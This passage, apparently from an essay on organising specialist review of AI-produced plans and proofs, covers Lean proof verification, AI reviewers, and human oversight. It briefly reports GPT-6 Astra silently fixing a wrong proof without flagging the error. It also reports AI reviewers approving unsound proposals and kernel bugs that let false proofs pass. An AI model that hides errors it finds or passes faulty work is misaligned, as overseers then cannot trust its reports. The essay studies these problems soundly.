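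Matching lists of assumptions and guarantees would not have exposed this error, because the navigators assumed metric units and the specification guaranteed them. But nobody had made sure that the software followed the specification. According to a later summary by NASA (2009), neither the programmers nor the testers used that document properly, and the investigation board found no evidence of a complete end-to-end test. So a guarantee is itself a claim that needs an owner, and the owner has to look at the actual file. For the next Mars mission, the board recommended a matrix for verifying every requirement, and asked that the technical staff who would use the ground software sign off on it. At this boundary, those users were the navigators.

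The lists could have caught a second problem, which was that the navigators assumed thruster firings would be rare and nobody had guaranteed it. They expected the orbiter to resemble an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor, which had symmetrical solar panels. The orbiter's panels were lopsided, so sunlight kept turning it, and the thrusters had to fire 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The extra firings made the units error add up faster. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel the effect of the sunlight, but they dropped the plan and nobody told the navigators. JPL's operations navigators had joined shortly before launch and had attended neither of the main design reviews, where they might have learned about the panels.

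The two teams had months to find the mistake. File errors kept the navigators from using the thruster data until April 1999, but within a week of first using it they could see the figures were too small. They raised this by email instead of through the formal anomaly-reporting system, and the spacecraft team did not understand their concern. The orbiter was also sending its own calculations of the same pushes to Earth, in the correct units. The navigators learned of these long after launch, and the board thought an early comparison might have uncovered the problem.

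The teams had emailed each other for five months without finding the error in the units. On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and the error was found two days later. People search harder after losing a spacecraft, so this comparison slightly overstates the benefit of checking together.

### The Himalayan glaciers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, also divides its work. For its 2007 assessment, Working Group I covered the physical science and Working Group II covered the effects on people and nature. Working Group II's chapter on Asia stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. To check that claim, a reviewer had to know how fast glaciers melt, which was Working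 Group I's subject.

The first group's volume had a sound 45-page chapter on snow and ice, as RealClimate's *IPCC errors* (2010) points out, but the Asia chapter cited a report by the environmental group WWF instead. *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley, Kargel, Kaser and colleagues, 2010) traces the claim further back. WWF had relied on a magazine story about an unpublished study, and that study gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. The next sentence in the Asia chapter was a forecast that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, although the Himalayan glaciers cover only about 33,000. It was probably miscopied from a forecast for all the world's glaciers, in which the year was 2350. To vanish by 2035, the Himalayan glaciers would have had to melt about 25 times as fast as they had in the previous four decades.

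Three groups were supposed to catch such errors. The chapter's authors had to assess their sources, outside experts commented on two drafts, and at least two Review Editors per chapter had to make sure the authors dealt with the comments. *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review that the United Nations and the IPCC requested from the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, used the IPCC's records to reconstruct what happened.

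Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticised it. In the second, David Saltz of Ben-Gurion University noticed that the glaciers would be gone by 2035 in one sentence but still cover 100,000 square kilometres in the next. The authors noted that they had "missed to clarify this one" and left the text as it was. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University referred them to research suggesting that some large glaciers in the western Himalayas were growing. They replied that they could not get hold of the papers and would consider them for the final version. The Review Editors did not insist on a better answer to either comment. The Indian government objected to the claim in the draft summary for policymakers and asked for a reference or a deletion. The writing team cut the passage from the summary, but it stayed in the chapter.

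Drafts of the second group's volume drew about 37,000 comments, 1,553 of them on Asia. But reviewers chose what to read, and RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, notes that nobody assigned a glacier expert to the Asia chapter. *In new row, UN climate body to probe Himalayan glacier forecast* (Hood, 2010) reports an interview with the glaciologist Georg Kaser, who co-wrote the letter and had contributed to the assessment. He said that the chapter's writers knew nothing about glaciology, and that his fellow glaciologists had concentrated on the first volume because they found that work more attractive. He also said he had warned colleagues of the mistake in late 2006, months before publication. In MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010), he added that a single glaciologist from the first group would have caught it by reading the second volume carefully.

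Kaser and several of RealClimate's writers had worked on the first volume, so they had some reason to place the fault elsewhere. But the InterAcademy Council, which had no such stake, similarly concluded that the best reviewers of a chapter may sometimes be authors from another working group. It put more weight on the comments that the authors received and did not act on. Someone therefore needs to be responsible for each boundary claim until every objection to it has been answered. Reviewers also need ready access to every work cited, as Cogley recommended. That access would have made the magazine story easier to spot.

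The schedule made matters worse because the IPCC's three working groups had to finish at nearly the same time, so the second group could not easily build on the first group's conclusions. For the next assessment, the IPCC gave the second group six more months. Similarly, an organiser who knows that toxicology depends on chemistry can have the chemistry checked first.

The IPCC (2010) conceded that the drafting of the paragraph had fallen short of its standards of evidence, but maintained that its overall conclusion about melting glaciers was sound. That seems right, because the 2035 date was absent from the final summaries for policymakers and no main finding depended on it. The date would not have counted as critical on a claim map for the whole assessment, so a coverage table drawn from that map would have missed it too. A map for the Asia chapter alone would probably have included it.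 Which claims are critical depends on how people will use the output, so an organiser has to settle the intended use before assigning reviewers.

### The quasithin groups

A gap can remain even when a coverage table has a name in every row. Mathematicians working on the finite simple groups found this out over more than twenty years. A group is a mathematical structure that describes symmetries, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification theorem lists every finite simple group. *A Group Theory of Group Theory* (Steingart, 2012) reports that more than 100 mathematicians worked on the proof, which filled 5,000 to 10,000 journal pages when they declared it complete in 1981. *Last Person Standing* (Corfield, 2009) quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who describes one or two people parcelling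 out tasks to many others, who worked individually.

The plan for the proof resembled a small coverage table. Solomon's *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* shows it as a box with four compartments, for groups that are small or large and "odd" or "even" in certain technical senses. The small even groups are called quasithin. Around 1980 Geoff Mason announced that he had classified them, and the others treated that case as finished.

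Mason never published the work. He sent a long manuscript to a few colleagues slowly, a section at a time, and people did not realise until the 1990s that it was incomplete (Aschbacher, 1998, *Quasithin Groups*). Michael Aschbacher, a leading figure in the project, admitted that he had read it only superficially. He believed that Mason could have turned it into a proof with enough work, but by then Mason had moved to another subject and had no interest in finishing. Aschbacher had also written his own treatment, which began where the manuscript stopped. It assumed the results that Mason said he had proved, so it could not close the gap.

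The project's way of counting may have encouraged this. Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated much of the work, told a congress in 1978 that perhaps 80% of the pages existed "either in print or in preprint form" (Gorenstein (1978), in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*). An unrefereed preprint counts the same in that figure as a published article. People also have little reason to go back to a theorem once they accept it as proved. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, call a proof an "inquiry stopper", because others may then cite the theorem and build on it. Group theorists built on the classification on a large scale. In an article excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher writes that virtually none of the major problems in finite group theory that were open before 1980 remained open in 2004.

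Aschbacher and Stephen Smith began a new proof of the quasithin case in January 1996, according to a second paper titled *Quasithin Groups* (1998). They published it in 2004 in two volumes totaling 1,221 pages, as given in the listing for an American Mathematical Society *Book Review*. The theorem held, so nobody had to withdraw the results that relied on it.

Unlike the orbiter's navigators and engineers, these mathematicians all belonged to one field, and any of several could have judged Mason's manuscript. The claim also had an owner, but the others had no record of whether he had delivered his work or whether a second person had read it. A coverage table therefore also needs a column for the status of each claim, such as "assigned", "delivered" or "read in full by someone else". Only claims with the last status should count as checked when somebody signs for the whole. The organiser also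 has to reassign claims whose owners have lost interest, which can happen in a two-week check as well as in a twenty-year one.

### Who should review a boundary

Pairing two specialists achieves little if they cannot understand each other, as the navigators and the spacecraft engineers could not. The sociologist Harry Collins and his colleague Robert Evans distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to discuss the field competently with its practitioners. Interactional expertise helps specialists understand each other. People acquire it by talking with practitioners for a long time, and they can have it without being able to do the work.

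Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent some thirty years studying the physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space, but he was not a physicist and did no research on the waves himself. He and a gravitational-wave physicist separately answered seven questions about the field, in a test that the journal *Nature* reported in 2006. One question was whether a laser detector could pick up a wave that made a ring of particles grow and shrink without changing its shape. Nine other researchers in the field then compared the two sets of answers and tried to identify the physicist. Seven could not decide, and the other two chose Collins.

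If Collins is right, the chemist on a boundary claim does not also need to be a toxicologist. It is enough that each reviewer can do the work on one side and that at least one can follow the other's reasoning. Where no such pair exists, the organiser can add a third person who can discuss the work with both. NASA's board wanted a systems engineer to play this role on the next Mars mission, as a "bridge" between the spacecraft, its instruments and the ground systems. Such a person can notice that two teams use one word for different things, or that an assumption on one side has no counterpart on the other. They should not approve a claim alone, because someone who can discuss a calculation may not be able to check it.

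The test is modest evidence for this, because it involved one unusually experienced man and nine judges, and it measured whether he could pass for a physicist, not whether he could find a physicist's mistakes. Few organisations can wait thirty years for a go-between to gain that much experience. People who have changed fields, or who have worked on mixed teams for a few years, are more realistic candidates.

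Collins's success also supports an objection to using generalists at all. Nine working physicists read two sets of fluent answers and could not tell which came from a physicist. Language models write fluently about every field, so a generalist who knows less than those nine might accept a model's account of why two parts of a plan fit together because it sounds like an expert's. The judge in an AI debate runs the same risk, and Syed and colleagues describe the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, with little testing at scale.

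The best approach is to let the generalist raise questions and leave the specialists to settle them. A generalist who asks "does the purity figure still hold after two years in the heat?" has helped, even if they can't judge the answer. To settle the question, specialists from both fields must accept a piece of evidence, such as a measurement or a data file. An explanation from the AI system doesn't count as evidence, however well written. In the orbiter case, anyone could have asked whether the file was in metric units, and the spacecraft's own figures would have provided much of the answer.

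This only partly answers the objection. A generalist who is already satisfied by a smooth explanation will not ask the question, so it will not appear in the table. It therefore matters when the reviewers write their lists. If the toxicologist lists what a safe dose depends on before reading the AI system's account of the chemistry, the list is more likely to include the assumption about storage, however convincing the account is.

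## Letting machines check what they can

Some rows of the coverage table need no specialist. The malaria plan assumes that 0.1% of a 200-milligram tablet is 0.2 milligrams, which anyone can check with a calculator. A computer can check much longer chains of reasoning just as conclusively, if someone first writes the claim in a language it can process. Many claims can't be written that way. An organiser can ask an AI model to review those, but has to allow for the possibility that the review may be wrong.

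### How a proof checker works

A formal proof includes every step, even those a mathematician writing for colleagues would leave them to fill in. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that checking a formal proof means going down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people leave it to a program.

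Lean treats every statement as a *type*, roughly as programmers use the word. "Whole number" and "text" are types, and a strict programming language does not allow a number to be multiplied by a piece of text. In Lean, a proof of a statement is an object of that statement's type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If someone gives it a proof of something else, the types do not match and Lean reports an error. A long proof combines an enormous number of these functions, and Lean checks it by confirming that the types match everywhere a function is used.

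A small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof. It rejects a faulty step whether the proof came from a mathematician, a search program or a language model that gets most of its attempts wrong. People therefore have to trust a few thousand lines of kernel code, but they don't have to trust the proof's author. Similarly, finding the factors of a huge number may take years, but anyone can check them by multiplying them together.

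A new proof can also use anything in Lean's shared library, Mathlib, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors.

In 1998 Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The proof had about 250 pages of text and relied on about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After several years they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but could not certify all of the computer calculations and had no energy left to try.

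Nobody could do much about the remaining 1% of doubt, because the referees could not point to a step that worried them. Hales responded by organising a formal proof, which his team finished in 2014. He reports that it took about 20 work-years and has some 500,000 lines. Few mathematicians would formalise anything if it took that much work.

AI systems have since removed most of the labour. On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its models had written in 11 days. Nick Katz and Luc Illusie had needed two months for just their section of Wiles's manuscript.

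### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where this function equals zero lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that if this is true, the count of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

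Alpöge found the proof with Claude over months of work and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note and no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take one person about ten years of full-time work to read at five minutes a page. Yet a day later the people who develop Lean and Mathlib declared their full confidence in the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) bases that confidence on four checks, each of which rules out a different way the announcement could be wrong.

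People first checked the formal statement by reading it, because a flawless proof of the wrong theorem is worthless. Mathlib already contained a two-line definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition excludes 1 because the function has no true value there, so Lean has to assign an arbitrary one. Alpöge used this definition instead of writing his own, so nobody had to wonder whether he or Claude had altered the statement to fit the proof.

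The next step was to compile the whole package in Lean, which shows whether any file is missing and whether Lean rejects any step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files without an error on the day of the release (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo did the same from Alpöge's original archive (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained an identical file of raw proof data.

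A package can compile without proving the theorem it is meant to prove. The author might have redefined a term used in the statement or added an extra axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. For the third check, the community wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and relies only on Mathlib. Two independently written tools, comparator and con-leche, compared this statement with the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code and found that they matched. Sutherland also listed the axioms the theorem depends on, found only the three that ordinary Lean mathematics uses, and confirmed that the project's copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte.

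The fourth check dealt with faults in Lean, which do occur. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. Three days later another user had reduced it to a short proof of a false statement, and the developers issued a fix within an hour of his report, according to the postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In September a security company found another bug, which let a short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pass in every stable version up to 4.33.1 (Trail of Bits, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with version 4.33.1, so compiling it without errors could not rule out that it exploited the same bug.

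The checkers therefore exported the raw proof, about 62 gigabytes, and ran it through several kernels written by different programmers in different programming languages. To pass them all, a false proof would have to exploit a fault in each one. The nanoda kernel took 28 minutes on a large machine, and con-leche took just over three. Con-leche and con-ron also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof if ordinary set theory is consistent. Because the exported file is plain data, malicious code in the Lean files could not tamper with the test.

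A few runs ended without a verdict. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron did not support one kind of definition in the proof and so did not process it. Another kernel, lean4lean, hit its time limit on five files and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. He logged these runs separately from rejections, which is the right practice whenever several programs share a check. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from the company whose AI wrote the proof. Claude Code did not decide any of the results, and they both published what others need to repeat the work.

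### Where people still have to read

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posed the four checks as questions in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), eight days before Alpöge's release. He was responding to a different set of results, 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had published on 6 October. OpenAI's models had produced them in an average of about three hours of work per result. Three of the papers without Lean code turned out to contain a sign error, and OpenAI has retracted them. Readers might conclude that the papers with Lean code are safe.

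But for about 38 of some 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for instance, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean file instead proves Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than it does, but it published the code alongside the papers, and a reader who sees "checked in Lean" next to a title assumes that the main theorem was checked. Finding the mismatch takes a person who knows both Lean and the subject, but it usually doesn't take them long.

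Checking a formal statement takes much longer when the statement needs new definitions. Buzzard gives a small example of an error, a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, with aⁿ + bⁿ never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. The line is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone competent in Lean would notice. But the statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, currently needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, which nobody can check at a glance.

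The classification of finite simple groups, whose quasithin case went unproved for two decades, now also has a formal proof, from the company Axiom. To know which groups are on the formal version's list, a person has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, including those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. Buzzard writes in his Xena post that he has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions, and that the strongest evidence that the definitions are correct is that Axiom's code proves the theorem.

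An accepted proof is evidence against mistakes in the definitions that would make the formal theorem false, but not against mistakes that would make it weaker. Suppose the library defines the largest sporadic group, the Monster, wrongly. Then the real Monster is missing from the list, the formal theorem is false, and no correct kernel would accept a proof of it. But if the list includes an entry that is too broad, or the definition of "simple" is too narrow, the theorem remains true and becomes easier to prove, so the check doesn't reveal the error. Reviewers with limited time should therefore look first for errors that would make the theorem too weak.

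When a claim on a claim map has a formal proof, the organiser can delete everything below it. With a formal proof, Wiles's six referees would have had only one line to read, the statement of the theorem. The organiser then adds the definitions used in that line to the map as critical claims, and each of them needs an owner.

### The written proof may be a different one

When an AI system delivers both a paper and a formal proof, a correct formal proof does not guarantee that the argument in the paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, together with a wrong proof, and asked for the argument in Lean. The wrong proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the right factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model found the right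 factors without pointing out the error and returned a correct formal proof, which a careless user could have taken as confirmation of the wrong one.

Their main case is a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026. It shows that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof sums a different series. For another estimate in the paper, the Lean code has a different bound and a different argument.

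Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code does not guarantee that the argument in OpenAI's paper is correct. They do not claim that the paper contains an error, and the blow-up itself is proved. The missing guarantee matters to a mathematician who wants to borrow the lemma for another problem, but not to one who only needs the final theorem. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. That result is about the worst possible texts, so it is little guide to how hard a particular paper is to translate. The practical remedy is to decide which claims people will rely on and ask for a formal statement of each one.

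Alpöge's proof avoids the difficulty, as Torres points out, because there was no written proof for it to disagree with.

### Checking without understanding

Some mathematicians doubt that this is an advantage. The computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the classic objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process rather than by checking off its steps. Colleagues read the proof, explain it at the blackboard, simplify it and use it in their own work, and they find errors along the way. In their view, a machine-length verification gives people nothing to explain or reuse, even when it is sound.

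They were writing about computer programs, which people then hoped to verify the way mathematicians prove theorems. A post on Lipton's blog, *the future of mathematics* (2020), observed that the question had since reversed and was now whether mathematics should become more like programming. Ken Regan, who writes the blog with Lipton, suggested there that a bug in Lean would probably be easier to catch than a human mistake, because it would show up repeatedly. The Collatz episode fits this, though a false proof of something less famous might have attracted less attention.

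Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, restates the objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He draws on an account of proof as a dialogue in which a sceptic refuses to believe a claim until the prover leaves no room for doubt. Lean automates the sceptic's role. Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he considers this an appeal to authority and says he does not know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Hardwig rejected this traditional view of knowledge, under which mathematicians know very few of the theorems they use.

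One answer is that human checking is much less reliable than the objection suggests. The twelve referees of the Kepler conjecture proof ended up 99% certain that it was correct, and group theorists relied for years on Mason's unfinished manuscript on quasithin groups. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and an expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in it with the help of AI models.

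People can also come to understand a proof after machines have checked it. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels, and all six accepted it. He has also been writing a guide for human readers with help from three companies' models. The second draft has 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions in classical language, none of which it proves outright. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects distilling the ideas to take years. Mathematicians can do this work knowing that the theorem is true, so they don't risk spending those years on a flawed proof.

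These replies are mostly convincing for someone who has to sign for a result. The person signing for a bridge wants to know that the calculation is right and doesn't need an elegant reason for it. But the objection still applies to the one thing the kernel cannot check, which is whether the formal statement captures the intended claim. A reviewer has to understand that claim to notice that the statement is too weak.

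### What AI reviewers are good for

Hardly any of the malaria plan's claims could be checked in Lean, because what harms a child can't be derived from axioms. A language model can assess any claim in any of the five specialties in minutes, but no kernel verifies its assessment as one would a Lean proof. Its objections turn out to be more useful than its approvals.

When an AI reviewer finds a fault, it can usually identify where the fault is, so a person can check it. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether the Navier–Stokes lemma matched the Lean code. In under four minutes, it found a discrepancy and gave the equation, the file and the line numbers, and the three mathematicians confirmed the discrepancy in the code. They had told the model what they suspected, which made its task easier. Anyone who doubted the reports about Masullo's draft could likewise turn to the page and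 check.

An approval gives a reviewer nothing specific to check, and models approve too readily. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested AI judges on 327 research proposals that human experts had also assessed for soundness. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved about 65% of the proposals the experts had labelled unsound and 91% of those labelled sound. A more aggressive prompt raised the share of unsound proposals they caught from about 35% to 85%, but their overall score rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, which implies that they also rejected many more sound ones.

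If an AI reviewer did equally well on a plan in which 5% of the claims are false, its approval would add very little assurance. Of 100 claims, it would approve about 90, of which roughly three would be false. An approved claim would have a 3.6% chance of being false, compared with 5% for an unreviewed claim. The reviewer would also object to about ten claims, about eight of them true. Specialists could check these objections in an afternoon and perhaps find two real errors, so the objections would be useful.

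### Whether people notice when the AI is wrong

An AI reviewer's report normally goes to a person, who might be expected to catch its mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people do this in two studies, using two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants were not experts, and they knew that the AI system was usually but not always right. It answered exactly 75% of the questions correctly.

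In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, recording a guess, discussing the question with GPT-3.5, and then giving a final answer. Discussion raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying it every time. Each participant had one question that the model alone got wrong. Only 72 of the 192 answered that question correctly, fewer than the half expected by chance. In 20 of these 72 cases, the model had simply changed its answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant had drawn out a contradiction or pieced together the answer, which is the skill that overseers need.

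Half of the participants first read two arguments by the AI system, one for each answer. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but they did better than the other participants on the questions the system got wrong. Recchia and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. It is mildly encouraging for debate, which also shows a judge arguments for opposing answers.

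The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For every question, they gave their own estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to test its answer. The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone again scored 75%. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions on the list likely to be useful.

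Participants' research made them more confident in the AI system's answer, even when the answer was wrong, and even in a later wave that paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think people took each detail they confirmed in the explanation as support for its conclusion. If so, when a wrong answer comes with nine true details and one false one, checking a detail at random would raise people's confidence in the answer nine times out of ten.

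Ten more people answered the same questions without AI help. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who had seen the AI answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was tiny, and Recchia and colleagues had not assigned people to it at random. Still, reading the AI answer first seems to have pulled both weak and strong participants towards the model's own 75%, which would be a drawback for an organiser who has recruited a good toxicologist.

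The participants were laypeople working with models from 2023, and a specialist judging a claim in their own field has knowledge that they lacked. Newer models are right more often, but they probably also make fewer of the obvious contradictions that revealed GPT-3.5's errors.

### Judging research proposals

Some claims can't be checked by looking up an answer, such as whether a research plan is worth following. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were poor at judging this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this skill on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs.

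The researchers' first impressions agreed 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% among judgements they felt strongly confident of after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, which left 92. To estimate how well another expert would do, they compared these preferences with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, and found 77% agreement. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals.

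The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. The others scored as low as about 41%, and none was clearly better than chance. Some changed their estimates by as much as 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. They also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. More thinking time helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, but did not reliably help the rest.

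The models that scored near chance included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best on general tests of AI agents. General ability therefore does not seem to be enough for this kind of judgement.

With only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about ten points either way, so the gap between 60% and 77% is uncertain. The scores also measure agreement with a few fairly junior researchers, who may be wrong. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the models could not search the web, and doubted that either side had given a considered opinion.

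### Machine checks for the malaria plan

The organiser can now go down the coverage table and decide what to hand over. Besides proof checkers and AI reviewers there are ordinary programs, which can rerun the plan's own calculations. A few rows might look like this:

| Claim in the malaria plan | Machine check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| One tablet a day contains at most 0.2 milligrams of the known by-product | Proof checker | Whether the purity figure and the dose refer to the same tablet |
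| With 3,000 children, the trial has a 95% chance of including a case of any side effect that strikes one child in 1,000 | Proof checker | Whether one in 1,000 is rare enough, and whether doctors would recognise the case |
| The price covers the cost of making the tablets | Ordinary program that recalculates the budget | Whether the costs are realistic |
| The toxicity studies found what the plan says they found | AI reviewer that quotes the relevant passage | Every mismatch, and whether the studies are any good |
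| No other by-product matters | AI reviewer that suggests candidates | The whole claim |
| 0.2 milligrams is harmless to a ten-kilogram child | None | The whole claim, from laboratory evidence |

The second row shows how a boundary claim can shrink. The chance that 3,000 children include no case at all is 0.999^3000, or just under 5%, if the cases are independent of one another. A proof checker can certify that permanently, so the statistician and the toxicologist, who owned the claim together, no longer have to discuss the arithmetic and can instead discuss whether a rarer side effect would also matter. If the reviewers write their lists of assumptions and guarantees as inequalities with units, a program can also test whether each assumption follows from a guarantee. The test would immediately catch a mix-up between pounds and newtons in the lists, but somebody would still have to look at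 the actual file.

The gain depends on how many claims machines can check. Suppose a proof checker settles 20 of the plan's 120 critical claims. If, as assumed earlier, 5% of claims are false and specialists find 80% of the errors, the chance that no false critical claim remains rises only from 30% to 37%, because the other 100 claims are as risky as before. Adding an AI reviewer that finds 35% of the errors the specialists miss would raise that chance to about 52%. This assumes that the reviewer's blind spots are unrelated to those of the specialists and of the AI system that wrote the plan.

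But if the specialists read the AI reviewer's approvals first and relax, finding 70% of the errors instead of 80%, the chance falls back to about 38%, and nearly all of the AI reviewer's contribution is lost. The specialists should therefore write down their own verdict on a claim before they open the AI reviewer's report, then use the report to decide where to look again.

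## Having separate groups repeat the critical parts

With one specialist per claim and no help from machines, the malaria plan has only a 30% chance of containing no false critical claim. The organiser can improve that chance by having a second specialist check each claim without seeing the first one's verdict. Suppose each specialist finds 80% of the errors, and their misses are independent. Both then miss a given error 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the time. Since 5% of the claims are false, each claim has a 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.2%, chance of containing an error that neither found. The chance that the plan contains no false critical claim rises to 0.998^120, or about 79%.

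But two specialists with the same training tend to overlook the same things. If each misses a share m of the errors, and their misses have a correlation of r, the chance that both miss a given error is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

The correlation is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both reviewers always miss the same errors. If m is 0.2 and r is 0.5, the probability that both miss an error is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%. When the first reviewer misses an error, the second also misses it 60% of the time instead of 20%. The chance of a clean plan is then 0.994^120, or about 49%, so doubling the number of reviews gives only about two fifths of the expected improvement.

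### What to repeat, and how

Few organisers can have everything checked twice, so they should start with the claims that most others depend on, which the arrows on the claim map show. In the malaria plan, one such claim is the purity of the tablet. The toxicologist uses the purity figure to judge the dose, and the engineer uses it to judge how long the tablets will keep. Both take it as given, so only the chemist checks it, and a late correction would force both to redo their work.

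Choosing claims this way mostly reduces rework. If all 120 claims are equally risky, a second independent review of any 40 raises the chance of a clean plan only from 30% to 41%. To lower the risk further for the same money, the organiser should include claims in the second review that are more likely than average to be wrong, such as boundary claims and claims that have already needed several fixes.

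A repeat can share more or less with the original, and whatever the two share goes untested:

| Kind of repeat | Example for the tablet's purity | What it can expose | What it cannot expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, new team | A second chemist works out the purity from the same raw measurements | Slips, and choices that another competent person would make differently | A faulty measurement |
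| Same question, new method | A chemist measures the same batch with a different technique | Faults peculiar to the first technique | An untypical or contaminated batch |
| Separate instrument and data | Another laboratory makes its own batch and measures it on its own equipment | Faults in the original batch or equipment | A mistake in the question, such as measuring the wrong by-product |

The easiest kind of repetition uses the same data, methods and even software. Particle physicists call this reproducing a result, and according to Junk and Lyons, a new graduate student often starts by reproducing the work of the student who has just left. A discrepancy at that stage usually has a simple cause. Agreement proves little, because any flaws in the original analysis are repeated too.

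### Four images of one black hole

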